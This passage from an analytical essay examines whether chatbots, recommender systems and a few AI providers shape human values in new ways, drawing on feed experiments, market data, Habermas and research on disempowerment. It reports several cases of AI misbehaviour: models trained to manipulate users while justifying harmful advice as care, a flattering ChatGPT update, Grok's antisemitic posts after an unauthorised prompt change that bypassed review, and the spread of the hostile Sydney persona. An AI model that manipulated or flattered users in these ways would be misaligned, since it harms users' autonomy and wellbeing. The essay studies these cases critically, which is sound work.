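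These results support the objection that AI is nothing new, but removing an influence is a poor test of what introducing it did. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that tested both. Nearly 5,000 American users of X were randomly assigned to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted users' opinions on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but switching the other way had no comparable effect.

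The likely explanation is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and that they kept following them after it was turned off. If the same happened on Facebook, the 2020 experiments came too late to detect it.

The results also give a rough minimum for X's performative power. Switching the algorithm on made people 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Taken at face value, this means X could change the answer of at least one in 14 similar users by changing their feed.

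The shift of 0.12 is at the lower end of the effects of three years of Chinese textbooks, though Gauthier and colleagues surveyed people who were still using their assigned feed. The shift is also about the smallest effect that Nyhan and colleagues could rule out, so the two sets of results differ less than they appear to.

Other studies disagree about whether algorithms change how people feel about political opponents. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed these feelings among 1,256 X users within ten days by moving hostile posts up or down. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on these feelings, and the YouTube experiments in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* found little effect. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and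 the amplification of divisive content on social media* points to a further gap in this research, which is that a ranking algorithm also changes what people post, but an experiment that alters a few thousand feeds leaves everyone else's posts unchanged.

The X algorithm did not change which party people identified with. The researchers' summary, published by the University of St.Gallen, suggests that deeper identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues. Values probably take longer too, so the feed experiments give little reason to think that recommender systems have changed them much so far.

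The studies also don't show whether the influence on X was incentivized. The algorithm made people use X more and promoted conservative posts, but nobody has shown that any shift toward conservatism among users happened because conservative users stay longer. A direct test would compare two versions of one system, one trained to raise today's engagement and the other to raise next year's. If the second version changed users' values more, and in the direction that raised next year's engagement, the influence would probably be incentivized.

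### Advertisers and missionaries optimize too

People were optimizing persuasion long before AI. By the 1920s, mail-order companies were printing coded coupons in different versions of an advertisement to see which one sold more. Missionaries give up sermons that win no converts. Religions also go through a kind of selection that nobody directs. The Shakers, who required celibacy, have almost died out, while faiths that encourage large families and send out preachers have spread. A believer may therefore hold certain values largely because they spread well, even if no one planned it.

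We can apply the substitution test by imagining a missionary society with ten thousand preachers. Every evening it counts the converts, and the next day all the preachers copy whatever worked best, without asking why it worked or whether it is true. Many people who have nothing against missionaries would find this society sinister, although it uses no AI, because it selects relentlessly for results. Real missionaries could do this only slowly and imperfectly.

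Critics of AI can accept all this and reply that selection among religions was useful in being slow. It takes generations, which gives reformers, rival faiths and rebellious children time to respond. The models that Williams and colleagues trained learned to manipulate in a few rounds. OpenAI was able to undo its flattering update within days, but only because somebody noticed the problem.

Measurement makes companies less likely to notice harm to people's values. Companies once used coupons to find out which advertisement sold more soap. Modern platforms record nearly every reaction of every user, so training can respond to tiny differences in engagement. But hardly any company measures what its users care about, so training doesn't correct a change in their values unless that change also lowers engagement.

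Finally, the critics argue that there may be no person who intends or understands the result. A copywriter who makes readers ashamed of their bodies to sell a diet knows what she is doing, and she can refuse or later tell a journalist. Religious doctrines are also selected without a designer, but they spread only through people who find them believable enough to repeat, and those people can argue about them. A model can learn a tactic in training and use it on Ana without any person having considered it first.

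Asking the model may not help, because its explanation may not reflect how it arrived at its answer. When Williams and colleagues had their models write out their reasoning, the text almost always justified harmful advice on the grounds of the user's well-being.

An unintended change is not necessarily worse for Ana than an intended one. But advertisers and missionaries sometimes reject a tactic that works because it troubles their conscience, and a training process has no equivalent check unless developers build one in. This is a loss of protection rather than a new mechanism, so it supports the protection reading of "different in kind". People still choose the score and can overrule it. In April 2025, one company decided both to release the flattering update and to withdraw it three days later.

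## Whether control by a few providers makes the difference

Critics who say that AI puts influence over values into too few hands may mean that a few firms supply most chatbots, that the models are much alike, or that a few people decide how each model behaves. One can be true without the others. For example, many firms could sell chatbots built on the same model, while a single supplier could offer models with very different outlooks. A country with only one chatbot could still let its citizens vote on how the chatbot behaves.

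### How many firms

Analysts agree that ChatGPT is the largest chatbot, but not on how far ahead it is.

| What the analysts counted | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users, end of May 2026 | 46.4% | 27.7% | 10.3% |
| Web visits, autumn 2026 | Below two-thirds | About 25% | 11.7% |
| Web and app sessions, September 2026 | Over 81% | Under 10% | Under 10% |

The shares of users come from Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), which also reports that every other assistant has less than 5%. The web visits come from International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). The sessions come from EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) and cover only six chatbots. Someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a week counts as one user of each, but adds 70 sessions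 a week to ChatGPT's total and one to Gemini's. Sessions are probably the better guide to influence, though neither count shows what people talk about.

Market shares also give a rough idea of how far different firms' biases would cancel out. Suppose each firm's model pushes all its users by the same amount s, and a separate coin toss for each firm decides whether the push is toward ambition or toward care for others. If firm i has a share wᵢ of the users, the average user's values typically move by

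$$s\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

This is about 0.55s using shares of monthly users and about 0.8s using shares of sessions. With ten firms of equal size, it would fall to 0.32s, leaving roughly 60% of the present movement measured by users, or 40% measured by sessions. For the 2,000 parish priests in the earlier example, it was about 0.02s. So there are too few chatbot firms for their differences to cancel out well.

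### How different the models are

The coin tosses represent each firm's bias as independent of the others'. If every model leans the same way, the average moves by s no matter how many firms there are. The models' biases are likely to be somewhat similar, because developers train on much of the same text, use similar methods to reward good answers, and sometimes train on the output of rival models.

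Liwei Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Most answers compared time to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The similarity may extend to things that matter more to people's values than metaphors about time, since the three models that Rahman and colleagues tested also pushed people's value priorities in nearly the same direction.

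People who write with these models can start to sound alike too. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles*, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha (2025) had Indian and American participants write about their own cultures, with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions made the Indians' writing more like the Americans'. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Vishakh Padmakumar and He He (2023) found that essays became more alike when people wrote them with a model trained on human ratings, but not with an earlier model that lacked this training. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before, so the convergence came from the model's contributions and is weaker evidence that the writers had come to think alike.

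### When models learn from the people they advise

Users' messages and ratings also help train later models. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) use a mathematical model to explore what could happen if neither users nor the AI took this into account. One AI adviser and N − 1 people try to estimate the same unknown quantity. Each person gathers imperfect evidence and treats the AI's estimate as an independent source. But the AI based its estimate on theirs, so they count their own evidence twice, and the AI then learns from their revised estimates.

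Let λ₂ be the weight that each person gives to the AI's opinion, and λ₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's. If the AI becomes more confident by one unit, each person's confidence rises by λ₂, and the AI gets λ₁λ₂ back from each of them. In total, the group returns

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2$$

If this is less than 1, the echo fades and the group eventually finds the right answer. If it is more than 1, the echo grows each round until it outweighs new evidence, and the group becomes certain of something false. With 100 people, that happens once both weights exceed 0.1.

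By the same formula, the number of advisers could also matter. If both weights are 0.15 and 100 people share one adviser, the group returns 2.25 units and locks in an error. If the same people split evenly among four advisers, each of which learns only from its own users, each group returns about 0.56 and the error dies out. If the advisers also learned from each other, the groups would lose some of this protection. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight when it comes from a larger group, so a large number of users doesn't guarantee lock-in.

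A newspaper could create the same loop without AI by polling its readers and printing the result as expert opinion. The model also assumes that there is a right answer. Ana can't measure whether she overrates ambition, so a shared error about values may be harder to correct, but it is also harder to say what would make it an error.

Qiu and colleagues tested the idea on 100 simulated people who consulted a simulated authority about topics such as whether population decline is good. The simulated people's opinions clustered near one extreme on all four topics. But these people had instructions on how much to trust the authority, and they never received new evidence.

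The data on real users are more ambiguous. They come from about 167,000 people who used ChatGPT's models through another website over one year. The trend in the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages turned downward each of the three times a new version replaced an old one. Over the whole period, though, variety fell among users of GPT-4 and rose among users of GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed the most active users individually, only two of six measures showed a statistically clear fall. The researchers call their evidence preliminary and say they aren't sure what caused the drops.

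### Two changes to Grok

The people who run a model can change its answers overnight, while a feedback loop takes many rounds. Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on X. Like most chatbots, it has a system prompt, a set of written instructions the model receives along with the user's message.

Early on 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's system prompt, and Grok started to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. According to xAI's statement, which IT-Online reproduces, the change was unauthorised and told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change got around the company's review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, tighten its reviews and have staff monitor Grok's answers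 around the clock. The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February.

In July, xAI officially changed Grok's instructions over the holiday weekend of the 4th, telling it not to avoid politically incorrect claims "as long as they are well substantiated" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025). Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler (Czopek, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, 2025). The company removed the instruction on 8 July. It later gave a different explanation, saying that an update to other code, live for 16 hours, had accidentally brought back old instructions (Engadget, *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, 2025).

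Neither change involved retraining the model. A few sentences of instructions were enough to alter what Grok told everyone, whereas a bishop who wanted a similar change would have needed thousands of priests to cooperate. Both changes were so crude that users noticed almost at once. Nobody appears to have measured whether they altered anyone's values. A chatbot that calls itself MechaHitler probably persuades few people, though a subtler instruction might persuade more.

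### Writing assistants with an opinion

Experiments with writing assistants have tested subtler instructions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant that the researchers had set up to suggest sentence continuations favouring one side. People with an assistant wrote more in favour of its side, and their own opinions leaned that way in a survey afterwards. Most of them did not notice that the assistant was biased.

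Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues repeated the test on other political questions with 2,582 people, and opinions again moved toward the assistant's side (*Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*, 2026). The assistant had more effect than similar text that people only read, which suggests that writing the words oneself plays a part. Warning people about the bias, before or afterwards, did not reduce the effect.

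These experiments measured opinions on single issues soon after the writing, so they don't show whether values changed or whether the effects lasted. They do show that whoever sets up an assistant can shift its users' opinions without their noticing. A research team did this with a few thousand volunteers, but in a popular email program the few employees who decide what the assistant suggests would have that power.

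### Written characters for models

A system prompt gives instructions to a model that developers have already trained to have a certain character. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character that Anthropic wants Claude to have. Anthropic uses the text in training, and it covers all of the company's general-access models but not some specialised ones. Its lead authors are Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who answered Hanson on drifting values. Many others contributed, including several Claude models. Claude had about 245 million monthly users by May 2026, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026).

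Askell and colleagues ask Claude to imagine a thousand different people sending the same message, because its choice of reply is closer to a policy than to an individual decision. A model that tends to give the same bad advice as Ana's friend gives it to everyone who asks, not only to Ana.

Claude's constitution lists concentrated power among the harms that Claude should avoid. People who seized power illegitimately used to need soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and sometimes enough of them refused. AI could do that work instead, so the constitution asks Claude to refuse to help with such seizures, even if the request comes from Anthropic. The other harm is the loss of epistemic autonomy, people's ability to form their own beliefs. The constitution warns against manipulation and against people depending on AI regardless of how reliable it is. Its stated aim is for Claude to help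 people "be smarter and saner, to reflect in ways they would endorse".

That aim would suit Ana well, but it is also a small group's view of how hundreds of millions of people should think. Askell and colleagues would prefer a world with roughly today's diversity and balance of power to a more centralised one built on values that now sound appealing. A critic could say that giving a whole family of models a single character is already a step toward centralisation. Askell and colleagues could reply that every model has some character, and that a model instructed to respect people's own reflection narrows their options less than a model whose character nobody had thought about.

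OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, reads more like a rulebook. It ranks instructions by authority, from rules that nobody can override down to defaults that a user can change, and includes sample conversations. It forbids the model to steer users toward an agenda of its own. Anthropic mostly prefers to train judgment, although Askell and colleagues accept that clear rules make violations easier to spot. Relying on judgment makes a model harder for outsiders to check, because it is easier to tell whether a model broke a rule than whether it showed good judgment.

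### What governments require of models

Governments, as well as companies, can shape the values a chatbot expresses. In China, rules that took effect in August 2023 require public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid them to produce content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment. Technical guidance from 2024 tells providers to test a model with at least 1,000 questions, 90% of which it must answer acceptably. The government that chose the attitudes in China's politics textbooks therefore also influences the country's chatbots, which won't rush through dull material as a teacher might.

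The United States government uses its power as a customer. An executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025 requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to keep out. Guidance from December 2025 directed agencies to put these terms into their contracts. The order doesn't cover models sold to the public, and the First Amendment would make a similar rule for them hard to defend in court. But a company that wants federal contracts may find it easier to adjust one model for everyone than to maintain two. Vendors can partly meet the order by disclosing their system prompts and specifications, so it may also make some of their decisions about how models behave easier to see.

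### By what right

In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence* (2021), Claire Benn and Seth Lazar discuss software that collects people's data and uses it to steer their behaviour, as recommender systems and targeted advertising do. They think critics usually make an interactional complaint, which is about what the software does to one person, for example that it manipulated her. They think critics should instead make a structural complaint, which is about the arrangement as a whole, including who gains power and knowledge from it.

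They find the interactional complaint about manipulation fairly weak. A single advertisement rarely works, little is usually at stake when it does, and people are harder to sway on decisions that matter to them. They also argue that manipulation is less disrespectful when it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose a company tries a trick on a thousand people and it works on one. If that person had as serious a complaint as someone the company was certain to manipulate, the other 999 would have nearly as serious a complaint, because a failed attempt is not much better than a successful one at the same odds. That seems implausible, since nothing happened to them.

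The same trick can still give the company a lot of power over the group, which Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation. In an election with ten million voters, an influence that changes one vote in 200 gives each voter little to complain about, but it changes 50,000 votes. If those voters switch sides, the margin shifts by 100,000. Only the company can measure the effect. Benn and Lazar compare this to a contaminant that may be in the water supply, when only one private firm can test for it and keeps the results to itself. Even an influence that doesn't work does damage if people come to believe that it controls their opponents, because they stop arguing with those opponents in good faith.

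The remaining question is what entitles the company to this power. Each user agreed only to use a free service, and none agreed to the power that their choices created together, so the usual appeal to consent does not settle the question. Benn and Lazar call this a crisis of legitimacy. On this view, Ana has little to complain about when a chatbot gives her career four paragraphs and her partner one, but she and everyone else can ask why a handful of companies should decide how much weight chatbots give to careers.

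The argument relies partly on evidence that online advertising hardly works, and chatbots have weakened that step. A conversation with a recent model shifted people's agreement with a policy by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. People also consult chatbots about the decisions that matter most to them. Individual complaints may therefore be stronger than in 2021. They add to the structural complaint rather than replace it.

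The structural complaint easily passes the substitution test. It would apply equally to a newspaper owner who could move 50,000 votes, so it doesn't support the idea that influence is worse because it comes from a machine. It does support the protection reading, because people have long wanted those with such power to be accountable.

### Established churches and national broadcasters

Older institutions were often more concentrated than chatbots are now. In 1549 the English Parliament ordered every parish to use a single prayer book, largely the work of Archbishop Thomas Cranmer, and a 1559 law fined people for missing church. The BBC had no television rival in Britain until 1955. Nazi schooling reached nearly every German child. In each case one provider had almost the whole audience, so in the coin-toss calculation the average would move by the full s. By contrast, nobody has to use ChatGPT,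 and members of the same family can use different chatbots.

The claim that no group this small has ever had such influence is therefore wrong. But the history doesn't show that concentration is harmless, since many societies came to see it as a problem and limited it. In 1689 Parliament let Protestant dissenters worship separately, and in the 1950s it created a commercial rival to the BBC, partly because many people disliked the BBC's monopoly. If chatbots resemble these institutions, that is a reason to expect limits on them too.

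Chatbot companies also differ from most of these institutions because they serve many people outside the country best able to regulate them. British voters could elect a Parliament that changed the BBC. If Ana lives in Portugal, the companies whose models she uses are probably in California, and she can't vote for the government with the most power over them. The Catholic Church is a precedent. Many kings objected to its influence because they couldn't control it, and some took over the churches in their countries.

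### Competition and open models

One reply to the worry is that the market is already restoring variety. Claude's share of chatbot web visits rose from under 2% to 11.7% in about a year, according to International Business Times, and ChatGPT's share has fallen. *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads* (Constantin, 2026) describes a market that is both growing and fragmenting. People can also use open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter.

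Other people can retrain an open model to undo its maker's decisions. In February 2025, the search company Perplexity released a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions censored in China. A church or school could also retrain a model to suit its own outlook. But someone has to know about a bias to remove it, and most people will use whatever model comes with their phone. Some of the leading open models, including DeepSeek's, are Chinese, so their developers work under China's rules on core socialist values.

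Competition helps less if every firm competes for the same thing. Rivals that all train their models to win users' approval may end up with similar models, and a firm whose model flatters less may lose customers. Benn and Lazar even suggest that large technology companies can enforce reforms only while they are big enough to hold off competition that drives standards down. They don't think handing the power to governments would solve the problem, because governments already have so much of it.

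Having more firms would protect people mainly if their models really differed. A regulator who looked only at market shares could approve of a market in which ten companies gave Ana the same advice.

### One document or a million parents

The other reply is that concentration makes influence easier to inspect, because anyone can read Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec and object to a particular sentence. There is no comparable record of what millions of parents tell their children, and few parents could write one.

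However, what a company publishes describes how it intends a model to behave, and the model may behave differently. Askell and colleagues acknowledge this and promise to report where Claude's behaviour falls short. Businesses that build products on Claude can also add their own instructions and keep them confidential. By July 2025, xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts for weeks. If the company's later explanation is right, other code brought back old instructions, so the published prompt would not have been enough to predict what Grok did. Outsiders need to test the models as well as read what companies publish about them.

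A million parents need less inspection than a few AI providers as long as the parents' mistakes are unrelated, because most of these cancel out. But parents also share mistakes. For generations, most of them taught their daughters to want less from life than their sons, and this took a very long time to change, partly because critics had no single text to criticise and no single institution to complain to. If a company looked for a similar bias in its model and wanted to correct it, it could correct most of it in the next round of training.

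## Whether people can answer back to what shapes them

Ordinary culture mostly passes through people whom others can question and change, and who share the results. If parents taught their daughter to want less from life than her brother did, she could ask them why. Some daughters did, and some parents changed their minds. Parents who didn't still had to live with the daughter they had raised. Critics who focus on AI's scale, personalization, optimization and ownership tend to overlook these features of ordinary culture. An influence that lacks them might differ from a parent's even if it reached no more people and was no more persuasive.

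### Upbringing and genetic design

The best-known version of this idea comes from Jürgen Habermas. In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001), he asks whether parents should be free to choose genes they hope will improve their children.

Habermas acknowledged that upbringing can be enormously powerful. But parents raise a child largely by talking to her, and they have reasons for what they expect, even if she is too young to follow them. As an adolescent she can reconsider those reasons, dispute them and to some extent break free of her upbringing. A gene contains no reasons that she could dispute, and Habermas called the genetic programme "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable".

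Suppose a couple want their son to be a musician. If they made him practise the piano for hours, he can tell them at 16 that they were living through him, and they may stop or apologise. If they chose his genes for musical talent, he can still have that argument, but they can't undo what they did. Habermas saw little problem if the son is glad of the talent, but he worried that a son might not be, and thought nobody could rule this out in advance. He accepted changes that prevent serious disease, because parents can presume that the child would agree to them.

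In *Autonomy, Natality and Freedom*, Pugh (2014) finds two arguments in Habermas's case against designing children. The first is that children may feel bound by expectations that their parents have built into their bodies. The second is that people need a starting point that nobody planned in order to see their lives as their own. The second argument hardly applies to AI, which reaches people after they are born. Another of Habermas's objections does bear on AI. He argued that a designed person can never change places with the designer, whereas ordinary children grow up, and many end up making decisions for their parents.

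### The case for treating them alike

Sorgner (2015), in *The Future of Education*, argues that education and genetic enhancement deserve the same moral verdict. In both, parents decide for a child who can't yet decide for herself. He also denies that education is reversible and genetic enhancement isn't. Some people born deaf can hear with an implant, and treatments that silence genes might one day undo a genetic change. Education can be permanent. Aristotle thought a character formed by years of repetition was practically impossible to lose.

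This answers the claim about reversibility well, but the claim about dispute less well. An implant changes the result without giving the child anyone to argue with. Still, someone whose priest taught her to fear hell when she was six may go on fearing it however many arguments she later wins against him.

Metapsychology's review, *The Future of Human Nature*, points out that upbringing, too, begins at birth, before the child can understand any of it. Parents may put a small child through tennis training so intensive that it leaves her unfit for any other career. Habermas accepts that this is objectionable for the same reason as genetic design. *Existentialism and My 'Postwolf' Dachshund* similarly notes that parents choose schools and religions, sometimes against a child's wishes, and that nobody asks whether she would have consented.

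Treating genetic design and upbringing alike, however, doesn't settle whether we should accept them or object to them. *Rereading Habermas in Times of CRISPR-cas* (Wienmeister, 2022) observes that burdensome upbringing does not strengthen the case for burdensome genes. Someone persuaded by Sorgner could become more accepting of genetic design or more critical of raising a child to play tennis. Likewise, if a chatbot resembles a domineering father, we could object to both.

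### Which side a chatbot falls on

In conversation, a chatbot looks much more like a parent than a gene, because people can question it. If Ana asks why it wrote four paragraphs about her career and one about her partner, it will answer, probably apologise, and write four about her partner. Few newspapers or fathers respond so readily. A recommender system is closer to a gene, because it selects without giving reasons and Ana can respond only by clicking on something else.

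But Ana's objection changes only the answer. The tendency behind that answer comes mostly from the model's weights, the numbers that developers set by training it, and a conversation doesn't alter those. A chatbot with memory may consider her complaint the next time she asks, but her sister will still get one paragraph about her own partner. By contrast, when Ana wins an argument with her mother, her mother may think differently afterwards, and Ana's younger brother may benefit.

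Habermas also assumed that parents could give the reasons behind their expectations. Ana could refute the reasons a model gives without changing what actually caused its advice. Parents rationalise too, but a mother who talks her daughter out of a job will hear about it from her for years if the advice was bad, while the company behind the model usually loses a subscriber at most.

Ana has an advantage over the designed child because she can stop using the chatbot, though someone who grew up with an AI companion may find stopping much harder.

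There may also be a political remedy. Habermas considered whether a democratic decision about genetic design could make up for the missing conversation between parent and child. He thought not, partly because a binding public programme for improving citizens would intrude too far into their private lives. A public decision about how chatbots should give advice looks more promising, because most of the people it affected could take part and could reverse it if they disliked the results.

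### Culture that needs fewer people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a similar argument about whole societies. They think people could lose influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power, simply because these stop depending on human participation. Their argument about culture goes roughly as follows:

1. Beliefs, customs, values and works of art compete to spread, and some spread better than others.
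2. So far they have all needed human carriers. Recipes and ways of settling quarrels spread partly because they helped the people who adopted them.
3. Harmful customs spread as well, but a custom that badly damaged a community tended to disappear when that community lost out to others.
4. Printing presses and cameras changed how culture travelled, but people still had to make it, choose it and take it in.
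5. AI systems can increasingly do all of these things.
6. Culture could therefore come to depend less on whether it is good for people, and it could do them more harm before anything stopped it.

The Shakers were celibate, so they depended on living members to win converts. If software had been able to preach for them, it could have kept seeking converts after the last Shaker died.

Kulveit and colleagues add that AI might favour ideas that AI systems can easily understand and pass on. It could also speed up cultural change, leaving people less time to develop "cultural antibodies", such as the wariness most of us have learned toward spam.

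Their main example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted its outbursts, newspapers wrote about it, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models could then slip into the same character after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues say the actual harm was small. People also still had a large influence on what happened, since Sydney spread because readers found it entertaining, and developers now usually train their models not to adopt the character.

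The third step is probably the weakest. Foot-binding lasted for centuries in China without ruining the communities that practised it. Nazi Germany did collapse, but only after killing millions. Kulveit and colleagues call the old protection imperfect, so AI may be weakening a protection that was never strong. It is also unclear how far an idea can become a *human* value unless people adopt it. The argument is stronger if AI systems act on ideas that few people hold, for example by running schools or companies according to them.

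They also describe a milder outcome, comparing it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America. Artists from these cultures have better tools and wider audiences than before, but the cultures have little influence on the states around them. Human culture might similarly flourish while losing influence.

### What the newer papers add

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) distinguishes three ways AI could displace people: as makers of culture, as selectors of what others see, and as the people others talk to about their beliefs. The third comes closest to Habermas's concern. If Ana works out what she owes her partner by talking to software, no other person has to work through the question with her.

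Sahoo also argues that people would not notice a loss of this kind the way they notice losing a job, because if AI changed what they wanted, they would be aware only of wanting something. This is plausible but hard to test, because contented people would fit the claim as well as unhappy ones. Sahoo proposes an index that combines four quantities: how much popular culture people make, how much of the selection they do, how much they talk to each other rather than to AI, and how varied AI-made culture is. The paper reports no values for the index. Sahoo also says that recommender systems have already radicalised politics and shifted elections, a much stronger claim than the mixed results of the randomised feed experiments support.

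Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, make the most direct claim of a difference in kind, calling AI agents a "qualitatively new coordinating substrate" in social life. They reason that the same software now both measures a culture and acts in it. The better it captures a culture's current state, they argue, the worse it predicts the culture's future, because its use changes the outcome. James Evans also co-wrote the paper that classed large models with print and markets, so he evidently sees no contradiction between the two views.

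Guilbeault and colleagues cite work showing, for instance, that researchers can use a map of published work to predict which discoveries different teams will make at nearly the same time. This supports the view that culture is measurable, but does little to show whether AI agents change it in an unprecedented way. The idea that a measuring tool can change what it measures also has a precedent, which Guilbeault and colleagues borrow from a study of finance, where models meant to describe markets also shaped them.

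### Influence in both directions

One objection is that people shape AI too. Models learn from human writing, and human ratings then determine which of their habits are kept. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) suggests studying these ratings as a form of cultural selection that people exert on machines. The resulting models affect how people behave, which affects the data for the next models. On this view AI is still part of human culture, and users may even correct it faster than congregations correct a church. For example, OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days.

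Han and colleagues offer a research agenda and do not measure this whole loop, but they cite experiments on one half of it. In one, a small proportion of bots that behaved partly at random helped groups of people coordinate better. So even very simple software can change how a group behaves, but the people in that experiment weren't retraining the bots.

The loop also gives a crowd much more influence than it gives any one person. Ana's thumbs-down has almost no effect among so many users, while her sulking at 14 could change the mood of a whole house. Individuals have just as little influence over much of ordinary culture. For example, nobody can change the meaning of an English word by objecting to it. AI may move some influence out of the household, where one person's objection matters, to a level where only many objections together do. Feedback from many users can also narrow the range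 of opinion instead of correcting an error.

Another reply is that many children could never safely answer back to their parents. Habermas says that adolescents can "in principle" free themselves from what their parents wanted, but that possibility is little help to a girl whose father hits her for doubting scripture. She can answer back more easily to a chatbot, because she can tell it her doubts without risking violence, ask it for the best arguments on each side, and disagree with it for as long as she likes. Most people can also argue with a chatbot far more easily than with a television station.

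Disagreeing with a chatbot is so easy partly because chatbots give in. If Ana convinces her stubborn father, she has some evidence that her reasons were good, but she learns very little from convincing a sycophantic model. So the freedom to disagree is worth more when the other side sometimes doesn't give in, provided it has reasons for this and can't punish her.

### An assistant with an old picture of its user

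An AI that responds to people's values can also fail them by updating too slowly. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) simulate people whose assistants learn their values and reflect them back. These assistants have no values of their own to promote, but they risk holding people to what they used to care about.

Each simulated person has a set of values, V, and an assistant with a picture of those values, M. There is also a set of values, E, that would suit present circumstances. At every step, two things happen:

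$$M_{\text{new}} = M + \lambda\,(V - M)$$

$$V_{\text{new}} = V + \alpha\,(M - V) + w\,(E - V) + \text{friends} + \text{chance}$$

The assistant moves its picture of a person's values a fraction λ of the way toward what the person values now. The person's values move a fraction α of the way toward the assistant's picture and a fraction w toward the values that suit their circumstances. Each person's values also move toward the average of their friends' values and vary slightly at random.

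Suppose Ana's assistant learned in her twenties that she was ambitious. As her parents age, she comes to care more about looking after them, but the assistant still treats her as someone who wants promotions, and this draws her back a little. For one person whose circumstances change at a steady speed v, the values end up trailing behind by

$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

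Without the assistant's pull, the gap would be v/w. With the researchers' standard settings, in which α and λ are both 0.1, the pull doubles the gap. If the assistant learned one-fifth as fast, the gap would be six times v/w.

The simulations, usually of 1,000 people, gave similar results after sudden changes. People whose assistants pulled on them strongly took longer to adjust. After an extreme change, those under a weak pull (α = 0.1) recovered quickly, while those under a strong pull (0.5) remained poorly adjusted. They also kept using their assistants, because people in the model judge an assistant by how well it matches them, and these assistants still matched them. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. Assistants that updated their picture of the user faster did much less damage.

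The simulation shows what follows from its rules, not how strong the pull is in real life, and nobody has measured α. The rules also leave out the possibility that an assistant helps people notice that circumstances have changed, which would raise w. The model assumes that the right direction is whatever suits present circumstances, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that it can't distinguish healthy change from harmful change. If a society were becoming crueler, an assistant that reminded people of their old values might do them good.

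Parents can cause the same lag. A mother may treat her 35-year-old son as if he were still 15, and some people do revert to their younger selves when they visit their parents. But they go home afterwards, and their friends and colleagues see them more as they are now. An assistant that someone consults all day is harder to get away from.

### How often people hand over the judgment

People who can answer back may also choose not to. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for this in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*. One version of Claude filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the rest. No researcher read the conversations. On a separate test set, over 95% of the ratings were within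 one level of a human's, which is a fairly loose standard on a four-level scale.

One of the ratings concerned how far users handed moral judgments to the AI.

| Level | What the user does |
|---|---|
| None | Uses the AI to clarify their own values |
| Mild | Occasionally asks for its opinion but keeps the final say |
| Moderate | Regularly asks it to judge right and wrong, for example whether they are a good person |
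| Severe | Systematically relies on its moral judgment over their own |

Severe cases made up between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 conversations. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, that would be 10,000 to 100,000 severe cases daily. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the group that includes Ana's question, had at least a moderate risk that the user would form false beliefs or hand over moral judgments or personal decisions, compared with under 1% of conversations about software development.

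In the moderate and severe cases about moral judgment, users nearly always asked for a verdict, such as whether they were wrong or whether a partner was manipulative, and Claude often gave one. They rarely pushed back, but the method partly guarantees this, because someone who argued with every verdict would probably not count as having handed over the judgment.

Sharma and colleagues found no case in which a user had clearly ended up with a moral judgment that went against their own values, but their method could detect a distorted value judgment only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. They did find people who regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, and some of them said "it wasn't me". Deferring to others is not always bad. The paper mentions children who rely on their parents and patients who rely on doctors.

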